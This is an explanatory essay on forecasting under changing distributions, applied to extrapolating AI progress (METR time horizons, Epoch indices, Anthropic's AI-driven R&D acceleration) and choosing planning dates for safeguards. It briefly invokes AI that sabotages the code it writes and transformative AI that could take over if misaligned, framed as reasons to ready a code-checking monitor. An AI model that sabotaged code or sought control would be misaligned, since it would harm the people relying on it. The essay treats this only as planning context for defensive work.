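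For squared loss, this threshold is roughly 2.7σ²/i for a window of i observations. If noise doesn't affect the comparison, a long window fails one observation after the mean jumps by 2σ, three after it jumps by σ, and 11 after it jumps by 0.5σ. The method reacts most slowly to small breaks, but old data also do the least harm after those breaks.

Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 periods in which the mean jumped from 1 to 2 halfway through, and forecast the 95% quantile under pinball loss. Total loss above that of the true quantile was 5.0 for the resampling method, 7.8 for a fixed window of 250 periods and 35.4 for using all the data. It was 20.4 for Huang and Wang's thresholds, with settings taken from their own experiments, because the thresholds allowed windows that were too long. When the mean followed a random walk, the fixed window did slightly better than the resampling method (4.9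 against 5.4).

They also applied the methods to daily losses on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from the end of 2006 to October 2025. The forecasts were of two risk measures that banks use: a high quantile of the day's loss, and the average loss on days that exceed it. The average scores were as follows, with lower scores being better:

| Period | Resampled thresholds | Huang and Wang's thresholds | 250 days | 750 days | All data |
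|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| COVID-19 | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

Both adaptive methods beat every fixed window over the whole period and during the first two crises, but the 750-day window was marginally the best in the tariff episode. Huang and Wang's thresholds did well in the financial crisis and the pandemic, though Li and colleagues think the thresholds overreact to temporary shocks. The evidence favours adaptive windows for this kind of data, which has thousands of daily outcomes and several large breaks to learn from.

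### A budget for change

A forecaster may be willing to assume a limit on the total change without assuming when it will happen. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, call this limit a variation budget, V. It caps the sum, over T periods, of the largest change in any forecast's expected loss from one period to the next. They measure regret as the forecaster's total expected loss minus that of someone who knows each period's distribution and always makes the best forecast. This benchmark is harder to match than the best fixed forecast in hindsight.

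For convex losses, if each outcome gives a noisy indication of which way to move the forecast, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The average per period is therefore of order (V/T)^(1/3). One way to achieve this is to take a method that does well against the best fixed forecast and restart it from scratch every (T/V)^(2/3) periods.

With T = 1,000 periods and a budget of V = 8, ignoring constants, the forecaster should restart every 25 periods, and the average regret is about 0.2. If the record grows to 8,000 periods and V is still 8, the interval rises to 100 periods and the average regret falls to 0.1. If V also grows, to 64, the interval stays at 25 periods and the average regret at 0.2. Besbes and colleagues prove that when the budget grows in proportion to time, no method can bring the average regret down to zero. A mean that can move by the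 same amount every week has a budget that grows this way, so a longer record eventually stops helping.

For squared loss, Huang and Wang measure change by the total distance the best forecast moves. If the best forecast moves by ρ each period, their upper and lower bounds on the average excess loss are both of order ρ^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as the shop's squared error. No method can improve on this rate for every possible path, although a forecaster who knows the path is a straight line can do better.

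Total movement can also overstate how hard a changing distribution is to forecast. Huang and Wang compare paths over N periods that move by 1/√N each time. With a million periods, each step is 0.001 and the total movement is about 1,000. If the path alternates between up and down each period, a forecaster can treat it as one stable stretch. If it keeps going in one direction for 100 periods before turning, it breaks into about 10,000 stretches. Their method's total regret grows with the number of stretches, and the method can be run without knowing that number in advance.

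### From tracking the present to forecasting a date

These methods estimate the current distribution and use it to forecast the next period. A forecast for a distant date must also allow for drift between now and then. If the shop's mean can move by up to 0.05 a week in either direction, in 100 weeks it could be anywhere within 5 of its present value. Under squared loss, the minimax-regret forecast is the midpoint of that range, which is today's mean.

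Suppose the shop will open a second branch once its mean sales have risen by 5. The limit on drift means the branch can't open for at least 100 weeks, but it sets no latest date, because sales might stop growing or fall. The limit on drift therefore gives the lower limit L in the range formula for pinball loss, but the forecaster still has to supply a horizon.

To get a date from the data, the shop has to extrapolate the drift, and the best window for this is much longer. If sales are rising by 0.05 a week, a line fitted to the last nine weeks has a standard error of 0.13 on its slope, so the shop can't tell whether sales are rising. With 25 weeks the standard error is 0.028, and slopes within one standard error of the true value give dates from 64 to 225 weeks away. With 100 weeks of steady growth, the range narrows to between 94 and 107 weeks.

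This precision depends on the slope staying constant. If the slope can change by 0.001 a week, a fiftieth of its present value, steady acceleration would bring the second branch's opening forward to 62 weeks from now. Steady deceleration would make sales peak after 50 weeks, only 1.25 above their present level, and the branch would never open. Twenty-five weeks of data would be too few to detect such a gradual change.

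## Is the pace of AI progress stable enough to extrapolate?

Many forecasts of AI milestones extend a trend line until it reaches a threshold, as the shop did to forecast the date of its second branch. The resulting date is only as reliable as the assumption about the trend's slope.

AI capability keeps rising, so its level is not stationary. Its growth rate might be constant, in which case a straight line would be the right extrapolation. If the growth rate changes too, a forecaster can look for a constant pattern in how it changes, but forecasts for distant dates then become less certain.

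### Why growth can depend on the level

AI companies use AI to develop AI, so the level of capability affects how fast capability grows. A simple model is

growth per year = g × s(C)/d(C)

Here C is the level of capability and g is a constant. s(C) is how many times faster research goes with AI at that level, and d(C) is how many times harder further gains have become. If s and d rise in proportion, growth is constant. A steady past trend therefore doesn't rule out feedback, since rising difficulty may have offset it.

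Suppose a capability index is now growing by 10 points a year, and s/d doubles with every 20 points gained. The next 20 points take 1.4 years instead of 2, the following 20 take 0.7, and the index would reach infinity after 2.9 years. Something, such as a chip shortage, would have to slow growth before then. If s/d instead halves with every 20 points, the next 20 points take 2.9 years and the following 20 take 5.8. Both cases start at the same growth rate, so a forecaster who knows only that rate can't tell which one holds.

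Whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more point always means the same improvement. A test score that goes from 50% to 73% to 88% is rising more slowly in percentage points but steadily in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). Changing the scale changes which extrapolation looks simplest, even though the series still crosses any given threshold at the same time. A forecaster should therefore test several extrapolations.

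### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

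The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. In between were two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, a line with a logarithmic acceleration term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. (Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, write out a long chain of working before they answer.)

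A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves on data they had not yet seen:

1. Fit each curve to the earliest part of the record, with at least four or five data points.
2. Measure its errors on later models.
3. Add one observation to the fitting data and repeat.

Epoch AI decided in advance to judge forecasts mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as including only record-setting models or only the main releases of three companies, and the broad conclusions held for all four.

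On the first three measures, the two separate lines forecast best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast as the other. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

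The test is good evidence that growth on the first three measures was not constant from 2023 to early 2026, but much weaker evidence about what replaced the old growth rate. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI checked the rankings by dropping observations, which it described as an approximate technique, not a formal test. A six-month criterion also can't settle a dispute about the next four years, because the gap between a straight line and a quadratic that start with the same slope grows with the square of time. The gap is 64 times as large after four years as after six months.

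The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes both subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

Fitting the two-line model also required knowing that reasoning models existed. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line, even with a perfect fit to the first.

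### Anthropic's internal data

METR, a non-profit evaluator, looked directly for feedback in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which is listed on its home page. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and the report is dated 5 November. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, computing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

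Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes estimates of how much AI progress has sped up. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3.

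Suppose a milestone was six years away at the old rate. At 1.9 times that rate, it is 3.2 years away, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.0 years. This calculation leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is whether the new rate will last.

Whether the acceleration lasts depends on its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, which might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had continued. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

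Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

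The public evidence on productivity is hard to convert into a rate of progress. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. Even a correct estimate for each researcher would not show how fast the whole company makes progress, which also depends on computing power and the time experiments take.

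METR gave reasons why the estimate of 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. The Russian outlet ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 1.2 times Epoch AI's, although the versions of the index and the periods differ.

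METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. A forecast several years ahead would be hard to justify on that basis, because shortages that don't matter when progress is at twice its old speed could matter at four times that speed.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models.

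METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest that the decline would slow.

The factor of seven depends on a small denominator, the earlier fall. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. If a flaw in the measurements had hidden half of the earlier fall, the true ratio would be 3.5. One possible flaw is a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, the units they predict. Tokens that cover more text are harder to predict, so a better model can look no better. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, who wrote *Broad timelines*, worries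 that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

Benchmark progress sped up in 2024 with reasoning models, but the loss hardly moved until it also accelerated in 2026. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration.

The two companies also explain their progress differently. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. Investment can level off when money or electricity runs short, while feedback from automation could strengthen as models improve, so the same recent trend supports different forecasts at the two companies.

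If growth on benchmarks changed in 2024 and again at Anthropic in 2025, two of the four years from 2023 to 2026 contained a break. Laplace's rule, applied as if breaks follow a stable pattern, gives an 88% chance of at least one more in the next four years, or 72% if only the first break counts. Four years is a tiny sample, and the calculation doesn't show whether the next break will be a speed-up or a slowdown. Even so, this record is a poor basis for assuming constant growth until 2030.

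### Extrapolating to a 2,000-hour task

METR's time horizon is the most common basis for extrapolation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR measures a task's length by the time human experts take on it, then fits a curve for each model relating its chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person would.

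Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. A convenient starting point is the result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts at roughly 16 hours. The number of doublings required is

log₂(2,000/16) = 7.0

The table multiplies this by several doubling times. Those in days come from METR (2026), which estimated them over different periods.

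| Doubling time | Months from May 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 20 | January 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 | September 2028 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 30 | November 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 45 | February 2030 |
| 7 months | 49 | June 2030 |

Changing the doubling time from seven months to four brings the forecast date forward by 21 months. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, and that alone moves the date by four months. Choosing a trend also means choosing how much past data to use, because much of the longest record comes from before the growth rate changed.

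A forecaster who expects feedback can assume that the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in early 2028 and becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, but those data end before the acceleration at Anthropic. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because the data contain no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

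Growth could also slow down again. *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and considered what would follow if the faster growth was an aberration and the seven-month doubling time returned by 2027. There was no sign of a slowdown by May. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page with an estimate of 5.3 hours, so the best horizon roughly tripled in under five months. This matches the 89-day doubling time, though two noisy estimates can't confirm it.

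The starting value is also uncertain. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which shifts the extrapolated date by 15 months if a doubling takes four months and by 26 months if it takes seven.

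The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

The largest gap is between these tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. According to ixbt.com, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours on real work. A three-hour horizon in late 2026 would reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2029 if it doubled every four months, or in the first half of 2032 if it doubled every seven months.

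Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Another OpenAI comparison shows a faster pace. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and they now complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Since their success rate is now higher on tasks twice as long, the horizon has more than doubled since March by this measure. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

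*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A project that takes a person a year usually requires many judgments like those needed to design a useful evaluation. The extrapolation is most credible for a 2,000-hour programming task with an automatic test at the end.

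### How forecasters have done

Past forecasts are another way to check extrapolation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months typically took 6 to 18 months.

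The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Todd also expected a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

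Forecasts of economic effects did better. Todd and most others expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the stated interval. In the other two cases, progress was faster than Todd forecast.

Todd explains that nobody knew in early 2025 whether growth would stay at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, so many of the forecasts were halfway between the two. With equal weights on the two trends, halfway is the best forecast under squared loss, even though it will be wrong whichever trend holds. Growth continued at the faster rate, which made every halfway forecast too slow.

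Correlation between the errors makes the long list of misses less informative than it looks. If each of ten forecasts was equally likely to be too slow or too fast, and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would be too slow is 1 in 1,024. With the same even odds, but normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance is 1 in 11. If one trend decided all ten, it is 1 in 2.

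A point forecast can also miss repeatedly on one side without being a mistake. A forecast of the 10% quantile, for example, should be too low nine times out of ten. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*. One would expect this of a scenario built around the most likely year when the median was later.

### What a predictable revision means

Nobody has yet been able to score forecasts of AGI, but people have revised them many times. If a forecast is a mean, a reader who can predict the next revision has found a mistake, because a coherent forecaster's mean today must equal the probability-weighted average of the means they might hold next year. The same is true of the probability that an event happens by a fixed date, because that probability is the mean of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens in time and 0 if it doesn't.

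Unlike the mean, the median of a forecast can be expected to change as the forecaster learns more, even if the forecaster has made no error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a law will pass in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will pass in 2050, and will learn next year which it is. The median today is 2030. Next year it will be 2030 with probability 0.6 and 2050 with probability 0.4, an average of 2038, so the forecaster can expect it to increase by eight years on average. The mean is 2038 now, and its expected value next year is also 2038.

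Even a mean forecast drifts later if we look only at events that have not happened yet. If the wait is exponential with an average of ten years, each year without the event moves the expected date a year later. In the 10% of cases in which the event happens during the first year, the date moves more than nine years earlier, so the average over all cases stays the same. But those cases drop out of any list of open questions, so a list of AGI forecasts can drift later even if no forecaster is biased.

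The size of the revisions is another test. If a probability starts at p and ends at 0 or 1, the expected total of its squared changes is p(1 − p). For a starting probability of 50%, this is 0.25, the total produced by 25 changes of ten percentage points. Someone whose forecast moves ten points every month for five years is probably overreacting to news.

AI Futures Project has published its authors' median dates for AGI over several years. A selection follows:

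| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had moved even further, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Both authors' medians moved earlier for years, then later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In January 2025, a reader extrapolating Kokotajlo's revisions would have chosen a date before 2027, just before he started moving his forecast later.

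From 2018 to early 2026, Kokotajlo revised his forecast nine times and changed direction only twice. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, there would be a 14% chance of two or fewer changes of direction. This is weak evidence of underreaction, and some of the pattern may come from reporting one change of mind in several stages. In 2025, his median moved from 2027 to the end of 2030, and the passage of time explains only part of that move.

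In early 2025, he moved his forecast later, partly because pretraining appeared to have slowed. OpenAI's loss figures suggest the slowdown was real but ended about a year later. In 2022, Lifland had moved his forecast earlier, from 2060 to 2050, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. Both were responding to evidence about a growth rate that later changed again.

### Whether to correct for past errors

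Adding the average past error to a new forecast is a form of intercept correction, which helps when the cause of the error persists. Forecasters can't usually tell how much of an error comes from a lasting bias and how much from a surprise that affected every question in the period. Suppose the lasting bias has a standard deviation of u, the shared surprise w and the error specific to each question v, all independent with mean zero and normally distributed. After k questions, the best correction under squared loss is

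average past error × u²/(u² + w² + v²/k)

If u, w and v are equal and there are ten questions, the forecaster should correct for 48% of the average error. With a thousand questions this rises only to 50%, because the questions all share the same surprise. Without a shared surprise, ten questions would justify a correction of 91%. Scoring more benchmarks over the same 18 months therefore adds little information, and scoring a second period with different surprises would add much more.

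The correction should also apply only to forecasters who still make the mistake. Todd stopped averaging the two trends by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, so shifting Todd's current forecasts toward faster progress to correct the old error would count the same evidence twice. A superforecaster who still expects growth to return to its pre-2024 pace has a much stronger reason to forecast faster progress.

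Whether to adjust a forecast also depends on its subject. The record supports expecting faster progress on mathematics and programming benchmarks than most people predicted in 2025, but it gives little reason to adjust employment forecasts the same way, since those were about right. A date for AGI depends on both kinds of progress and on how soon the slower kind catches up.

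## Choosing a planning date for transformative AI

People who have to prepare for advanced AI must pick a planning date now, even though forecasters disagree about how long the recent acceleration will last. How much this disagreement affects the date depends on how harmful it would be to choose one that is too early or too late.

Suppose an AI company wants an independent system that checks AI-written code for sabotage. It needs the system by the time an "Automated Coder" arrives. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each year the system is late adds a to the loss, because nobody is checking the code. Each year it is early adds b, because its staff and computers sit idle. This is pinball loss, so the best date is the quantile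 of the arrival date's distribution at level b/(a + b).

An Automated Coder falls short of transformative AI, since it could write all of a company's software and leave most of the economy unchanged. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In August 2026, the three authors gave these quantiles:

| Forecaster | 10% (best if a = 9b) | 50% (best if a = b) | 90% (best if b = 9a) |
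|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Largest gap | 5 months | 26 months | about 40 years |

If each year the planning date is too late costs the company nine times as much as each year it is too early, the choice of forecaster barely changes the date. If the costs are equal, the choice moves the date by about two years. If each year too early costs nine times as much as each year too late, the choice determines whether the company plans for this decade or for the second half of the century.

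The late dates also depend most on personal judgment. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which moved the 90% quantile from about 2035 to 2050. Lifland also made his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model.

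A reader of the update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging, and measured the gap by the ratio of their waiting times. One author replied that medians of one day and ten days would imply very similar actions, so the ratio is a poor measure. The difference in years is also a poor measure, because a one-year gap matters more when the event is close. The author wanted a measure between the two.

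Regret is a good candidate for measuring how much the forecasters' disagreement matters. Suppose the company adopts Kokotajlo's date but Lifland's distribution is correct. If we interpolate linearly between the published quantiles and set the smaller of a and b to 1 per year, the regret is 0.1 when a = 9b, 0.7 when a = b, and 80 when b = 9a. The same disagreement can therefore be trivial or very important, depending on the user's ratio of a to b.

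January 2027 was less than five months away at publication, and few companies could build such a system that fast. A company that can't meet the best date should aim for the earliest date it can manage, because each further month of delay raises the expected loss. If the work takes 18 months and starts in December 2026, that date is June 2028. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, starting at once is best if a is at least 0.7 times b. The threshold is 1.6 times b under Halstead's forecast and 2.9 times b under Lifland's. A company that thinks a late year is three times as bad as an early one should therefore start at once under any of the three forecasts, so it doesn't need to settle which is right.

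### Pooling the forecasts or preparing for the worst

A company that can't choose between the forecasters can pool their probabilities by averaging them with equal weights, or ignore the forecasters and use the range formula. The range formula needs limits, so suppose the company treats January 2027 as the earliest possible date and plans only 20 years ahead, counting any arrival after January 2047 as January 2047. The pooled dates are calculated by drawing straight lines between each forecaster's published figures, including Halstead's 60% for January 2030 and 80% for January 2035.

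| Costs | Pooled date | Worst-case date |
|---|---|---|
| a = 9b | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| a = b | December 2028 | January 2037 |
| b = 9a | January 2047 (the cap) | January 2045 |

Without the cap, the last pooled date would be around 2056 to 2062, depending on how Kokotajlo would spread the 10% of his probability that lies after April 2030, which can't be determined from the published quantiles. The choice of pooling rule makes little difference to the other two pooled dates. Averaging the three dates instead of the probabilities gives February 2027 and December 2028.

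When a = 9b, the worst-case date is two years later than the pooled one, because the worst case for an early date is 20 years of idleness and the minimax rule gives that as much weight as a sudden arrival. The pooled forecast gives about a 51% chance that an Automated Coder will have arrived by January 2029.

If an early year counts as 1, moving from the pooled date to the worst-case date lowers the largest possible loss from about 20 to 18 but raises the expected loss under the pooled forecast by about 4.4. That is a bad trade unless the company thinks the three forecasters know almost nothing. The trade is better if early and late years count equally, because the largest loss falls from 18 to 10 and the expected loss rises by 3.3 to 3.7, depending on Kokotajlo's last 10%. A cautious company might accept that, although a longer planning cap would make the worst-case date even later.

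### Broader milestones

Many safeguards have to be ready for a bigger development than automated coding, such as transformative AI. As Ord defines it in *Broad timelines*, transformative AI could take over the world if misaligned. His median forecast for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years after the essay, or about 2029 to 2126.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast date for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

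These two dates are easy to misuse because they are medians conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave that about an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so 2050 is the experts' unconditional 40% quantile, and 2047 is the superforecasters'. The experts also gave conditional quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Treating the experts' median answers as one person's forecast gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. Interpolating linearly between 2050 and 2065 gives an unconditional median of about 2057.

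| Forecast | a = 4b | a = b | b = 9a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (three authors, pooled, no cap) | June 2027 | December 2028 | about 2056–2062 |
| Transformative AI (Ord) | 2031 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| AGI (expert panel) | 2039 | about 2057 | after 2100, or never |

The rows differ in both forecaster and milestone, so the gaps between them don't measure how long AI would take to get from one milestone to the next.

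If planning a year too early is as bad as planning a year too late, a planner who mistook 2050 for the experts' median would aim about seven years too early. This would add only about three quarters of a year to the expected loss, which is nearly flat between 2050 and 2057 because the probability of arrival rises only from 40% to 50%. When a distribution is this broad, getting the last few years right is seldom worth much effort.

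A bigger concern is that the panel may be underestimating the speed of AI progress, as superforecasters have on recent AI questions. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and the medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In addition, the AGI question asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and they may take a while to agree. Both points favour an earlier planning date than the table gives, though neither determines how much earlier.

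Small changes in a question's wording can matter more than all of this. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, with 1,580 usable responses. The median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The organisers don't know why answers to such similar questions differ by 56 years. A planner should at least check that the forecast's milestone is the one that makes the safeguard necessary.

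### Would a portfolio be better than a date?

Ord's objection to naming a single year applies to planning as well as to communication. He imagines explaining Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution to a policymaker, who concludes that nobody knows whether the event will come next year or six presidential terms from now. Ord thinks this summary is better than "four years". He also compares a minister who picks a convenient date within the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

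Ord's alternative is a portfolio in which some projects would produce results soon and others only if transformative AI comes late. By 2035, there could be a different set of leading AI companies, double-digit unemployment or a Chinese lead in chips. A plan built around today's politicians and firms might then be useless, while a research field founded now could have hundreds of members. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives early. He wants governments to hedge more against early dates, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be planning too much around them.

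This is a strong case against publishing a year on its own. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) needed a note, added seven months after publication, to explain what the year in its title meant. But someone still has to decide when each project in a portfolio should be ready, and the projects have different losses. The same person, using the same distribution, could rightly choose January 2027 for an emergency plan and a different date for a university course.

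The calculation can also produce a portfolio of systems with different dates. Suppose that a late year costs the company 9 and that an idle year of its checking system costs 4.5. The level is 1/3, and the pooled forecast gives December 2027. Now suppose the company could also set up a crude check that prevents half of the harm and costs only 0.5 for each idle year. The crude check would prevent 4.5 of harm a year, and the full system would prevent the other 4.5. The level is then 0.5/(4.5 + 0.5), or 10%, for the crude check and 50% for the full system. The company should have the crude check ready in January 2027 and the full system in December 2028, a year later than it would need the full system alone.

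Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than the crucial events of 2027 might allow, or if it has no fallback when those events take longer. Using the two systems together comes closer to passing this test than using either alone.

Pinball loss includes the cost of a safeguard sitting idle, but it leaves out Ord's point that the safeguard may no longer work when it is needed. A system designed for the AI of 2027, for example, may not work on the AI of 2040. A planner can add the cost of rebuilding to b. But if the design would be worthless after a few years, the loss is no longer a straight line, and the planner has to compare the expected losses of particular designs and dates.

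### Giving early dates extra weight

Another objection is that some possible futures deserve more attention than their probability alone would justify. If transformative AI arrives soon, few people will have prepared for it, so each person's work could matter more. The newsletter Multiplier applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make their later policy work 40% more effective each year until 2036.

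The starting point is a distribution of when the most important decisions about AI will happen, based on a conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The newsletter then counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work from 2029 to 2036, counts work after 2036 one third as heavily, and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

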